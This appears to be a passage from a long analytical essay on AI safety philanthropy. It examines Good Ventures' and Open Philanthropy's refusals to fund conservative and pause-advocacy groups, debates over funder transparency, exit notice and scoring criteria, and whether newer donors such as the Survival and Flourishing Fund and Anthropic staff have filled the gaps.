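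Other events could also have turned Republicans against the field. Habryka himself had partly blamed President Biden's executive order on AI. Moskovitz's donations to Democrats were public, and Republicans could object to them whatever his foundation funded. The refusals may have contributed, but the order and the donations would have caused some hostility without them.

The timing is inconclusive. Good Ventures had been open to more conservative work for less than a year when the Department of War posted its slogan, and new think tanks take years to build trust in Washington. Refusals in 2023 or 2024 could still have left the field with fewer Republican allies in 2026. A better test would compare Republican offices that had hosted a Horizon fellow or worked with FAI with similar offices that had not. If the first group was no friendlier to AI safety, extra grants would probably have changed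 little.

It is also unclear how far the hostility reached beyond officials. Forlini cited a Politico poll in which 63 percent of Americans said AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. A majority that large almost certainly includes many Republicans, and public opposition to AI seemed to have grown since the administration started attacking AI "doomerism" on social media. Conservative groups that worry about AI have also emerged, such as Humans First, which Coefficient Giving does not appear to have funded. The American right could evidently develop its own concerns about AI, although such groups may want quite different policies from those Open Philanthropy's grantees spent years developing.

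Money from Moskovitz might even have hurt a conservative group. Republicans could have portrayed the group as a front for a major Democratic donor, and a think tank that depends on their trust could lose more from that than it gained from the grant. Muehlhauser had seen cases where an organization could achieve more if most or all of its money came from donors other than Good Ventures. He did not say that any of these organizations were conservative, but the reasoning applies well to conservative groups. This argument would have been a better defense of the refusals if another large donor had been ready to fund these groups instead.

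Some people in the field defended a focus on Democrats. A commenter on *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* thought it had been the right choice before the 2024 election, arguing that Trump would do whatever he was paid to do on AI and that the industry could pay more. A LessWrong commenter who worked at an AI lab would have traded much of Open Philanthropy's AI safety funding for more political influence, because who won a presidential election could matter more than many grants.

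Habryka replied to the LessWrong commenter that Open Philanthropy would have very little influence on who won. He also thought that secretly cutting off work associated with one party did more harm than an open cut of the same size, because people could no longer tell what was fundable or trust what the funder told them. The bet on Democrats was also risky. When Republicans won in 2024, AI safety groups needed allies in the party where they had the fewest, and even generous new grants could not quickly change that.

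## What a dominant donor owes the groups it turns down

Critics often make three complaints at once: that Good Ventures should have funded the work, that it should have said openly what it would not fund, and that it should have withdrawn funding more slowly. Someone can reject the first and accept the other two, because a donor's right to choose causes doesn't settle how it should treat people who depend on those choices. For example, some people who wanted to know which conservative groups Good Ventures would not fund did not object to the refusals themselves.

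Jason, the commenter who had noticed that Muehlhauser left out Good Ventures, took this position in the lukeprog thread. He thought it was generally wrong to criticize donors for declining to fund work that conflicts with their values, but he wanted "fairly high transparency" from a funder this important so that everyone else could adjust. Someone who cares about an area that Good Ventures has ruled out might do more good by earning money and donating it than by working in that area, and anyone considering a job there should know that the biggest funder won't support it.

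A forum member replying to the 2024 announcement welcomed the withdrawal because they thought projects do better with funders who wholeheartedly believe in them. But they were disappointed that Open Philanthropy's public statements now seemed carefully worded to be defensible, and worried that readers would learn less from them.

### Saying what it will not fund

The main argument for openness is that it helps others plan. Because Good Ventures published no list of its 2024 exits, forum members pieced one together from rumors and private conversations. Berger pointed out that his post had twice invited other funders to get in touch. But the post named only one area, digital minds, and one commenter asked how a donor interested in wild animals was supposed to learn that groups working on wild animals now needed money.

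When one foundation supplies more than half the money, its preferences can decide whether a group exists. A founder who doesn't know those preferences may spend months on an application that has no chance. A small funder can keep its preferences private without doing much harm, because a founder it turns away can try elsewhere.

Moskovitz wrote that he was not detailing specific decisions because people used any further information as "additional attack surface area". In his experience the attitude in effective altruism was "give an inch, fight a mile", so he would "choose to be less legible instead". He later explained that he meant attacks from inside the movement, where people wanted to debate every boundary with him in public and in private messages.

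What happened next partly supports his view. After hours of answering questions and objecting to the "PR risk" label, he concluded that speaking up at all had been a mistake. Several participants told him that his comments had been unusually helpful, but he had little reason to speak up again.

His argument is stronger against explaining every decision than against publishing a plain list of excluded areas. A list would also have started arguments, but keeping quiet did not prevent them. One forum member told him that confusion was building because so little was public, and that he was taking the brunt of it because he was the one who engaged. Three months earlier, another had asked Berger for concrete examples of how Tuna and Moskovitz influenced grants, and had received no answer.

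The donors also didn't have to do the explaining themselves. Open Philanthropy could have published the list and answered questions about it.

Some entries would still have been damaging to publish. If Good Ventures had announced that it would not fund certain conservative groups, Republicans could have quoted the announcement against every AI safety group it did fund. Good Ventures could have avoided most of that damage by privately giving a clear answer to anyone seriously planning such a group, but this would not have helped small donors, who also needed to know where the gaps were.

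### How much notice

One commenter on the 2024 announcement was worried by Berger's apology for the "negative surprise" and asked how quickly Good Ventures was leaving. The commenter accepted that past grants don't oblige a funder to keep giving. But a large funder's earlier grants help make groups dependent on it, so its departure hurts them, and several groups then need new money from the same few donors at once. The commenter compared this to mass layoffs, for which Americans expect more notice because many people will be looking for similar jobs in the same place.

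Open Philanthropy had made a slower exit before. In 2021 it turned its criminal justice program into a separate organization, Just Impact, and gave it $50 million over three and a half years, according to Fox News. There seems to be no public timetable for the 2024 exits, though at least one group, Lightcone, received an exit grant.

Giving notice would have been fairly cheap. Another full year of support for everything Good Ventures dropped would have cost less than 5 percent of its annual giving. Moskovitz could object that he was short of attention, not money, but a final grant takes less attention than an open-ended relationship. Of the three complaints, this one would have been the easiest for the donor to address.

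Phasing out grants slowly doesn't help groups like the Center for AI Policy, which never had Open Philanthropy's money. Such groups can still reasonably expect a prompt and clear answer.

### Blame for what grantees do later

As an example of being blamed for a grantee's later actions, Moskovitz cited his 2019 grant to a group that later backed Chesa Boudin, the San Francisco district attorney whom voters recalled in 2022. He said the grant was for "totally unrelated work".

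He did not name the group, but Real Justice PAC fits the description. It sponsored the committee that fought Boudin's recall, according to *In the Matter of San Franciscans Against the Recall of Chesa Boudin*, a settlement with the FPPC, California's campaign finance regulator. Open Philanthropy lists four grants to the PAC in 2018 and 2019, totaling $2 million.

If this is the right group, the example is less clear-cut than Moskovitz made it sound. The largest 2019 grant, for $750,000, went into an account limited to work outside California, which supports his point that the money did not pay for Boudin's defense. But Open Philanthropy described the purpose as electing "reform-minded candidates" in prosecutor and sheriff races, and Boudin was a reform-minded prosecutor. Nobody in 2019 could have foreseen his recall, but opposing it was the kind of work the PAC was set up to do.

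A donor is clearly responsible for the work a grant pays for, and has some responsibility for what the grantee was likely to do next. It seems unreasonable to blame the donor for an opinion the grantee voices years later on another subject.

Political opponents don't make these distinctions. In 2026 a Fox News article criticized Coefficient Giving's old criminal justice grants, which a spokesperson said had ended in 2021. One was a $24,000 grant to the Free Migration Project, and the article quoted the group's 2026 Instagram post calling to abolish ICE, the federal immigration agency. The funder was criticized even though it had also given $612,000 to the American Conservative Union.

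Habryka had told Moskovitz that he didn't need to defend every grant. He argued that the public lets billionaires buy yachts without an explanation, so it could also tolerate unexplained giving. The Fox article suggests he was too optimistic, at least about political giving, which promotes a cause in a way that buying a yacht does not.

His stronger argument was that a donor is also responsible for what it leaves out, and that Good Ventures had paid for AI safety to grow while neglecting the places where people in the field argue and coordinate. He compared this to a manager who hires quickly, ignores the company's culture, and is then at fault when the new employees ruin it. Moskovitz complained that people blamed him "even for the things we don't do".

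Every donor who could have funded a neglected project shares some responsibility for its absence. Each donor's share would normally be very small, but in AI safety there were few other donors. Moskovitz also can't easily feel responsible for the distant effects of a gift while disclaiming responsibility for the more direct effects of withdrawing one.

### An independent endowment

One proposed remedy was for Good Ventures to make a single large gift to a legally independent organization. That organization could spend the money quickly or over many years, and Good Ventures could truthfully say that it no longer controlled the grants.

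Moskovitz doubted that critics would accept the excuse. Besides Boudin, he mentioned FTX, the cryptocurrency company that collapsed in fraud. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had funded many of the same causes before the collapse. FTX's foundation was entirely separate from Good Ventures, but outsiders saw Moskovitz as another follower of Bankman-Fried's worldview.

Habryka agreed that an endowment would not protect Moskovitz's reputation. He also disliked adding layers between a donor and work the donor wants to support but not be associated with, because doing so damages trust. He still favored an endowment because it would create another real funder. He had argued for one for years and thought it was now too late. Moskovitz was sympathetic and said he might return to the idea if the field could not attract more donors.

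Just Impact is the closest thing to a test of whether an independent body protects a donor from blame for new grants. Five years after the split, Fox still blamed Coefficient Giving for criminal justice grants, but the grants it listed were ones Open Philanthropy had made before the split, and it did not blame Coefficient Giving for anything Just Impact had funded since. The article therefore shows that a donor can still be blamed for old grants after leaving a cause, but it is poor evidence that an independent body offers no protection over new ones.

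Moskovitz had a moral objection to paying for a platform for people he loathed. An endowment would not have resolved it, because he could not have stopped an independent organization from providing one. He preferred to make Open Philanthropy less dependent on him by finding other donors, and said he would be happy to leave its board or expand it to dilute his vote. Habryka doubted this would be enough. He thought a new donor giving more than about $200 million should set up a separate organization, because Open Philanthropy's staff would keep taking Moskovitz's interests into account.

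Moskovitz's recent giving through the Survival and Flourishing Fund is a similar, smaller arrangement, but unlike an endowment, it lets him stop whenever he likes.

### Written scoring criteria

Green-Lowe wanted funders to publish how they would score proposals. He had spent five years at HomeBase, an organization that ran yearly grant competitions for homelessness services in about 30 counties. Applicants knew the scoring system before they applied. A program that moved people into housing could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had promised, three for enrolling clients in health insurance and two for helping them raise their incomes. For qualities that couldn't be counted, independent judges rated each proposal against a detailed description, and HomeBase averaged their ratings. It then published the scores.

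He would let funders override the totals as long as they wrote down why. He thought this system would make it harder for grantmakers to favor work they happened to like, and that applicants would know what to aim for.

The replies his own group received show what he was complaining about.

| Funder | What it told the Center for AI Policy |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | Good at developing policy, but doubts about its political skills and lobbying record |
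| Longview Philanthropy | Doing good work, but other opportunities were more promising |
| Long-Term Future Fund | A standard rejection, then informal comments from individual managers |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Anonymous comments, including one from an adviser who mostly deferred to people in Washington |
| Macroscopic Ventures | No reason given |

None of these funders shared a score or a benchmark. Green-Lowe asked how many media citations, congressional meetings or edits to bills Open Philanthropy would have expected for $2 million. He wrote that if he had known the answer in 2023, he might have changed the center's work or turned down the job.

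Open Philanthropy's email was more informative than he acknowledged. In it, Open Philanthropy confirmed that it applied an "especially high bar" to 501(c)(4) advocacy groups because donations to them were politically sensitive and had worse tax treatment, which made money scarce. This is the clearest available evidence that it held lobbying groups to a higher standard than other applicants. Open Philanthropy also wrote that an ordinary charity could do what the center did well, such as developing detailed policies. A founder who knew this at the start might have set up a charity instead, or kept the lobbying arm small.

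Groups that did not lobby also received vague refusals. Apart Research, an AI safety research group, said it had been unlucky with the depth of Open Philanthropy's reviews and had missed chances to respond to the funder's doubts. The vagueness is therefore a fair criticism of how funders treated applicants, but not evidence of a bias against advocacy.

Scoring AI policy work is much harder than scoring a homeless shelter. A shelter achieves its purpose when someone sleeps indoors, but a meeting with a senator's aide matters only if it eventually helps prevent a disaster. Green-Lowe pointed out that a malaria funder can watch infection rates fall and learn which grants worked, while an AI funder may learn whether it succeeded only when it is too late to change course. He used this to argue that grantmakers' instincts were untested, but the points in a scoring system would be just as untested.

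One grantmaker worried about Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being useful once people aim for it. Lobbyists scored on how many meetings they hold could fill their calendars with unimportant ones. Green-Lowe replied that funders could score the quality of meetings too, and that restaurants that know what is on a food inspector's checklist still have to wash the dishes to pass. But food inspectors know that clean dishes prevent illness, and nobody has comparable knowledge about which meetings prevent an AI catastrophe.

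A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund once suggested a common unit, the "micro-doom", equal to a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of catastrophe. A project that lowered the risk by 0.01 percentage points would be worth 100 micro-dooms. The manager later decided that such estimates were too difficult to do correctly and that funders mostly had to rely on their best judgment. Green-Lowe answered that if funders could not estimate a project's value even roughly, they should support every plausible project in the best category, which he thought was advocacy. His conclusion doesn't follow, because choosing the best category requires the same kind of estimate.

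Another manager at the fund doubted that any functional fund had formal criteria. This was wrong, since Green-Lowe had examples from several foundations, but those examples don't show that formal criteria would suit AI policy.

He estimated that writing and explaining a scoring system would cost Open Philanthropy at least $600,000 a year, against more than $100 million in AI governance grants. The money is a minor obstacle, but staff may be harder to find. Peter Favaloro, a technical safety grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, said a shortage of grantmakers had held back its work in his area. Hazell (2026) estimated in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that only 30 to 60 people in the world did the job, and expected them to direct more than $1 billion a year soon. At $1 billion, each would direct roughly $17 million to $33 million. Green-Lowe suggested recruiting grantmakers from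 ordinary foundations to check budgets and targets while technical advisers judged the research.

A more modest version of his proposal would avoid most of these problems and wouldn't require anyone to estimate the probability of catastrophe. Funders could explain any special standard before people apply and, after a long investigation, tell rejected applicants which criteria they didn't meet.

### What Coefficient Giving now discloses

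Open Philanthropy's call for AI governance proposals did list what it looked for:

- a convincing account of how the work would help
- a record of success
- good strategic judgment
- awareness of the risks
- cost-effectiveness
- a suitable size for the program

Open Philanthropy said it weighed these six considerations "holistically", and it gave no points or weights. Green-Lowe thought its email to him touched on at most three of them. Neither Open Philanthropy nor Coefficient Giving seems to have replied publicly to his demand for scores or published any.

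The public now gets less information about approved grants. Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages* said that it published almost all its grants "because we value openness and information sharing". Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, which describes the current policy, says that each fund has a database with the "vast majority" of its grants, but the short written summaries that once accompanied most of them stopped in mid-2025. Readers can still see who received money, but often know less about what it was for. The policy also allows exceptions where publicity could endanger grantees or make their work much less effective, especially in sensitive political settings, and these could easily cover the advocacy grants that critics most want to count.

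Other large foundations also limit what they disclose. The MacArthur Foundation's *Information Sharing* commits the foundation to publishing information about its grants, but keeps its deliberations confidential and protects its relationships with applicants. By that standard, Coefficient Giving has no duty to publish its internal arguments about a rejected group. Stating which kinds of work are ineligible would reveal much less.

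### The fear of criticizing the donor

Groups that depend on one funder may also be afraid to complain about it. In *Ozzie Gooen's Shortform*, Gooen wrote that the power imbalance made many people uncomfortable discussing Open Philanthropy openly, though he added that its assurances helped. One person who commented on the 2024 exits would not name any sources, to keep the account anonymous.

Muehlhauser wrote in the lukeprog thread that it was "fine and normal" for grantees to disagree with Open Philanthropy. It had funded hundreds of people who rejected basic premises of its work on catastrophic risks, including some who doubted that AI could cause a catastrophe.

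Habryka accepted that Open Philanthropy was happy to work with its critics, but he was concerned about Good Ventures. His "honest best guess" was that public criticism of Good Ventures or Moskovitz could very much influence whether a recommended grant succeeded, while criticism of Open Philanthropy mattered much less. Muehlhauser's assurance doesn't address this concern, because he was speaking about disagreement with Open Philanthropy, and a skeptic about AI risk is not necessarily a critic of Moskovitz, who pays for the grant.

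The "chilling effect" that Moskovitz acknowledged concerned Open Philanthropy's employees, not its grantees. He did not say that grantees who criticized him would lose money. As far as he knew, nobody had lost a job over the changes, and he said that many of the staff agreed with Habryka rather than with him.

There is no public case of a group losing a grant because it criticized Moskovitz. Habryka told him directly that the combined grants of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures were "quite bad for the world", and Lightcone still received some of his money two years later. But that money came through outside advisers, so it is weak evidence of how Good Ventures would have treated a critic.

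The most outspoken critics, Habryka and Green-Lowe, had both been turned down before they published their main complaints. Fear among current grantees could explain this, but so could the fact that people who have been refused have more to complain about. The funder can't tell whether a silent grantee is afraid or satisfied, so it can't learn how common the fear is from the criticism it receives. An anonymous survey of grantees, run by someone with no grants to give, would be a better guide.

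## Whether the refusals narrowed the field's agenda

A funder narrows a field's agenda if people pursue fewer kinds of work than they would have with other funding. Two groups of critics accuse Open Philanthropy of doing this to AI policy, but they object to different omissions.

### Complaints from outside and inside

Many critics outside the AI safety community study harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination and surveillance. They say Open Philanthropy's money drew policymakers away from those harms and toward speculative catastrophes. Politico brought this complaint to a wide audience in 2023 with its reporting on Horizon's fellows in Congress and federal agencies.

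Advocates within the safety community share Open Philanthropy's fear of catastrophe, but they say the funder favored research and quiet policy work over mass politics, public confrontation and alliances with the right.

Both complaints can be true, because the outsiders object to the problem Open Philanthropy chose, while the advocates object to its preferred methods and allies. If a foundation paid only for laboratory research on one rare disease, doctors who treat common diseases might say it had distorted medicine, and patients with the rare disease might be angry that it wouldn't fund a campaign for cheaper drugs.

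The two groups of critics sometimes want the same thing. A union's campaign against an AI company could please both, although a campaign about human extinction would please only the advocates. Complaints from both sides therefore don't show that the funder has found a sensible middle, as they might if one group wanted more lobbying and the other wanted less.

Work on present harms also has its own donors. Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals*, backed by ten philanthropies, offers $10 million for American communities' efforts to shape AI in education, work and culture. Open Philanthropy's grants didn't stop other foundations from paying for such work. If Open Philanthropy crowded out work on present harms, it probably did so by taking up lawmakers' and journalists' attention, which is hard to measure. The advocates' complaint is mostly about money, so grant records are more useful for testing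 it.

### The advocates' argument in four steps

1. One funder supplied most of the field's money.
2. That funder declined to support certain kinds of work.
3. Other donors did not replace the money.
4. With the money, the field would have done more of this work.

The argument depends on all four. If other donors had replaced the money, for example, the refusals would not have changed what the field did.

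The funder's dominance is the easiest part to establish, because Good Ventures supplied more than half of the philanthropic money at the end of 2024. That dominance may not last. According to the Associated Press, Berger said in July 2026 that Coefficient Giving might "grow a lot", but he did not expect it to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role" in the coming wave of philanthropy.

The evidence of refusals is stronger in some areas than in others. Open Philanthropy's staff confirmed that Good Ventures would not fund some conservative advocacy, and Moskovitz defended the decision to stop funding the rationality community. But no group advocating an AI pause is publicly known to have applied and been refused.

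Outsiders have also misjudged what the funder would support. In 2024 Habryka listed groups that he thought could no longer get Open Philanthropy's money, and a commenter reposted the list under Tremlett's forum question about lost funding. Habryka was quite uncertain about Redwood Research, but his best guess was that Open Philanthropy would turn it down if it applied. Stan reported that Redwood later received a grant of about $36 million from Coefficient Giving.

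Habryka thought that Open Philanthropy would rarely tell a group it was too controversial, and that a group that failed to "get the hint" would receive less and less funding. This could narrow a field without any written refusals, but his mistake about Redwood shows how hard it is to infer such a policy from outside.

Some gaps had more ordinary causes, such as the shortage of technical safety grantmakers that Favaloro described. He added that when his team looked for opportunities it was missing, it was surprised by how few excellent projects were ready for funding. Technical research was short of funding even though Open Philanthropy wanted to support it. Some advocacy groups may have gone unfunded for the same reasons.

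### How much harder it became to get funded

Todd's estimate is still the best available measure of what exclusion cost a group: access to about a quarter of the philanthropic capital, and a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times higher. He based the second figure on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 round, where he helped judge applications and could see which good proposals still lacked money.

He gave no calculation for either figure. The figures also cover more than the areas Good Ventures left in 2024, because he included groups that it did not fully fund for other reasons, such as think tanks abroad that were wary of American money. The estimate therefore doesn't measure what a group loses by being conservative or by calling for a pause.

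Suppose a project normally needs to do 10 units of good per dollar to get a grant. Todd's range would raise that requirement to between 15 and 30 for an excluded group. A project that does 12 units would get a grant if Good Ventures liked its field, but not otherwise. The field loses the projects that meet the normal requirement but not the higher one, and Todd did not estimate how many there were. If most pause proposals would have done less than 10 units, the higher requirement made little difference to them.

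A quarter of the money could be enough for the excluded kinds of work. If they deserved 20 percent of the field's budget, the other donors could have paid for all of it by leaving nearly everything else to Good Ventures. Todd urged donors to move in this direction by looking for gaps in the excluded categories. The higher bar suggests they hadn't done so by the end of 2024.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund published a list of groups that would have received more if it had given away another $5 million or $10 million. Todd treated the list as a source of ideas and warned that the advisers had put less effort into these extra recommendations. He had heard that new donors were beginning to make larger grants, and he expected them to cover the most pressing gaps better within a couple of years.

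### What other donors covered

The quickest documented replacement of Good Ventures' money came outside AI safety. The Navigation Fund agreed to cover the shortfall through 2026 at Wild Animal Initiative, which funds research on the welfare of wild animals. Tremlett already knew of this case in November 2024, when he asked organizations whether they had lost Good Ventures' money and found other funders. He had not heard from many other organizations, and few of them answered his question.

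Wild Animal Initiative's experience shows that one sympathetic foundation can replace a large donor within months. But it is weak evidence about AI advocacy, which needed a donor willing to accept political controversy. Groups that had closed, or still hoped Good Ventures would fund them again, also had less reason to answer a public question.

For AI safety, the main replacement was the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Its advisers recommended $34.3 million in its 2025 round, well above the planned $10 million to $20 million, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. The 2024 round came to just over $19 million. A late-2023 round came to $21.3 million, but that included $9.6 million from Lightcone's Lightspeed Grants program, according to the fund. The fund has sometimes run more than one round a year, so these are not annual totals.

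Several of the 2025 grants went to the kinds of groups that critics say Open Philanthropy neglected:

| Group | Why it is relevant | Recommended | Part that required matching gifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Calls for a halt to AI development | $1,607,000 | $1,392,000 |
| Lightcone | Lost Good Ventures' support | $1,311,000 | $500,000 |
| Foundation for American Innovation | Republican-leaning think tank | $777,000 | None |
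| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Lobbies Congress | $772,000 | None |
| Encode | Opposed OpenAI's restructuring | $516,000 | None |
| AI Lab Watch | Tracks AI companies' safety practices | $371,000 | None |
| Center for AI Safety | Led the 2026 statement against Anthropic | $289,000 | None |

The fund recommended a grant to the Foundation for American Innovation worth about four fifths of everything Open Philanthropy had given that group for AI policy. It also recommended $251,000 for OAISIS, which helps whistleblowers at AI companies. The fund therefore replaced some money for conservative groups and groups that confront the industry.

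The totals overstate how complete the replacement is, because about $9.7 million of the round depended on recipients raising matching money from other donors. MIRI was guaranteed only $215,000 of its $1.6 million without matching gifts. The fund wanted to encourage other donors and make groups less dependent on it, which is sensible, but a group that other donors avoid will find it harder to raise the match.

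The Survival and Flourishing Fund's published list does not include PauseAI, PauseAI US or ControlAI, but it covers only most of the fund's recommendations, so the fund may have supported one of these groups. The Future of Life Institute gave PauseAI US $200,000, about two thirds of the annual budget the group had planned in late 2024. That was enough to sustain a small campaign but not a national one.

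The Survival and Flourishing Fund was also too small to replace Good Ventures. Its entire 2025 round was less than a tenth of the roughly $400 million in public AI safety grants that Coefficient Giving made that year. About $3 million of the round was for GovAI, FAR AI, MATS and RAND, which Coefficient Giving was already willing to support. The fund could have given that money to excluded groups instead, but it would have had to abandon its aim of making the favored groups less dependent on one donor.

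A newer program could help the think tanks outside the United States that Todd was concerned about. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a 2026 call for proposals with Macroscopic Ventures, offers about $10 million for work on how countries other than the US and China can make AI safer, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2 million. The call is for researchers, writers, builders and conveners, so it looks more useful to policy groups than to a protest movement.

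### A platform without vetoes

In July 2026 Habryka opened a Lightcone funding platform that lets several donors consider the same applications. *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka 2026) lists tentative commitments of about $24 million for the first round. Tallinn offered $10 million if other donors matched it. Moskovitz planned to give about $5 million, and $10 million over the first year if the round went well. He founded Good Ventures, which had stopped funding Lightcone two years earlier.

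Each donor ranks the projects they want to fund, or the evaluators whose judgment they trust. Donors who want the same project split the cost in proportion to how much they are giving away. If Tallinn had $10 million to give and Moskovitz had $5 million, and both wanted a group to receive $90,000, Tallinn would pay $60,000 and Moskovitz $30,000. If Moskovitz did not want to fund the group, Tallinn could still pay the full $90,000.

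Lightcone Commons complains on its website that funders "aggressively police the associations and reputations of their grantees". Its own rules limit the damage one such funder can do by preventing any donor from blocking another's grant. Lobbying groups organized as 501(c)(4)s can apply, and the evaluators include Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, who both want a halt to AI development.

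But donors can still restrict their money however they like, and a pause group that appeals only to Tallinn would remain dependent on him. The platform helps unusual donors find unusual groups, but it doesn't make donors more willing to fund unconventional work.

Some people worried that money was becoming too easy to get. In November, Young (2026) wrote in *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?* that the field might be returning to the "freewheeling regranting" of 2022, and asked which of those grants had done the most harm. Regranting, which FTX's Future Fund used before the company collapsed, lets chosen individuals give away a donor's money. Looser funding could support a good campaign that a cautious funder would refuse, but also one that turns lawmakers against AI safety.

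### Money from AI companies and their staff

Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, more than six times Open Philanthropy's grant to Americans for Responsible Innovation, and later raised its support to $40 million. Public First Action is a bipartisan 501(c)(4) that works on child safety, worker protections and safeguards against AI's wider risks. This is a lot of new money for moderate political work, but the group does not campaign for a pause, and a company is unlikely to fund a sustained campaign against itself.

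The OpenAI Foundation, another large source of funding, gave $50 million to 163 nonprofits in October 2026 for community services, the arts and local journalism, according to its *Supporting Communities* (2026). The average grant was about $307,000, slightly more than PauseAI US had planned to spend in a year. The program was never meant to fund safety advocacy, so it shows only that AI wealth can grow quickly without reaching the groups Good Ventures left out.

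Anthropic's staff could eventually make a bigger difference. At the price in the November 2026 share sale, the co-founders' promise to give away 80 percent of their equity was worth $112 billion, according to the Associated Press. The company also matches employees' gifts of shares, but many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, so this money could have replaced very little by the end of 2026. The co-founders could also change their minds. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) reported that their pledge is voluntary and revocable, according to the company's filing.

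The possible sums far exceed what excluded groups need. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* cites an estimate that Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation could give $37 billion to $100 billion a year across all causes. Just 0.1% of the lower figure is $37 million, more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round.

When one donor supplies most of the money, a single refusal can keep a group small. If hundreds of new donors each have millions of dollars to give, a pause campaign needs to persuade only a few of them, even if the rest dislike it. This advantage shrinks if the new donors all follow the same advice, which is a real possibility in a field with so few grantmakers.

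Anthropic's employees may also have similar tastes. The forum member who urged donors in 2026 to support 501(c)(4)s expected most of the employees' money for AI safety to go to technical research. The member also warned against letting one company's view of how to make AI safe become the whole field's view. If that happened, the field's agenda would change little even though it had many more donors.

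Employees also have a financial reason to avoid pause campaigns, since a halt to AI development would probably reduce the value of any shares they still hold. But owning a stake in Anthropic does not always stop a donor from funding its critics. Tallinn led the company's first major investment round in 2021. His money later supported MIRI, which wants to stop the kind of work Anthropic does, and the Center for AI Safety, which later organized the statement against Anthropic.

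Moskovitz was also an early investor. He and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally, according to a spokesperson cited by the Associated Press. This removes one motive for protecting the company but does not show that either wants to fund its opponents.

The new donors' fortunes also rise and fall together. Chen wrote a list of funding questions for an AI safety summit in October 2026 and posted it in November for a week of forum discussion on funding strategy. One question was how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80 percent of their value or revenue within two years. A respondent said that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had estimated the chance at 10 percent, but that they would have guessed higher. Chen suspected that Tallinn's and Moskovitz's wealth also depended heavily on AI.

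A crash could therefore hurt the old donors and the new ones at once. Stan made a similar point about independent investigations of AI companies, which increasingly depend on wealth from those same companies. Another of Chen's respondents was less worried, because safety work might be less urgent if AI progress had stalled.

So far, the newer money has mostly gone to moderate political groups, research organizations and some critics of the companies. The Future of Life Institute's grant is the clearest case of an institution funding a pause campaign, and it is very small by comparison.

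### The field that might have existed

Nobody can observe what AI safety would have looked like with a different main funder, and the answer depends on which alternative one imagines. If Good Ventures had never entered the field, pause campaigns might have received a larger share of a much smaller total, but not necessarily more money. Fewer people might also have known enough about AI risk to join the campaigns.

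The advocates usually imagine that Good Ventures gave the same amount but excluded nothing. In that case, Lightcone's leaders might have spent less time raising money, and the Foundation for American Innovation might have hired more staff. Both groups survived, however, so the field did not lose their kinds of work altogether. The loss is harder to estimate for groups that people never founded because they expected no support.

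Hazell, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, gave grounds for thinking such losses could be large. He wrote that organizations like his had a strong record of starting valuable groups that would not otherwise have existed, and he described recruiting founders as part of the job. If grantmakers deserve credit for the groups they help create, their decision to leave an area alone probably means fewer groups appear there. But success in finding people to run research organizations doesn't prove that the same grantmakers could have found good protest leaders or conservative lobbyists.

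The nationwide protests of October 2026 complicate the advocates' case. They took place without any known grants from Coefficient Giving, so mass politics evidently did not depend on this one funder. The unions and activist groups behind the protests already had members and experience that a new AI safety group would have taken years to build.

New donors can widen the field's agenda from now on, but they can't make up for the years in which a small campaign might have grown. Someone who trained as a researcher in 2023 because research jobs were available may not want to become a lobbyist when more lobbying money arrives in 2027. A group that closed in 2025 has lost its staff and many of its contacts in Congress.

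Coefficient Giving is now testing how far a large funder can shape a field by asking for new groups. It launched Project Tailwind in September 2026, telling potential founders that there are "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns". If many capable people apply, that will suggest the field had more potential founders than past applications revealed. It would also strengthen the case that clearer support could have produced more advocacy groups, although organizing a protest movement or winning Republicans' trust takes different skills from running an audit organization.
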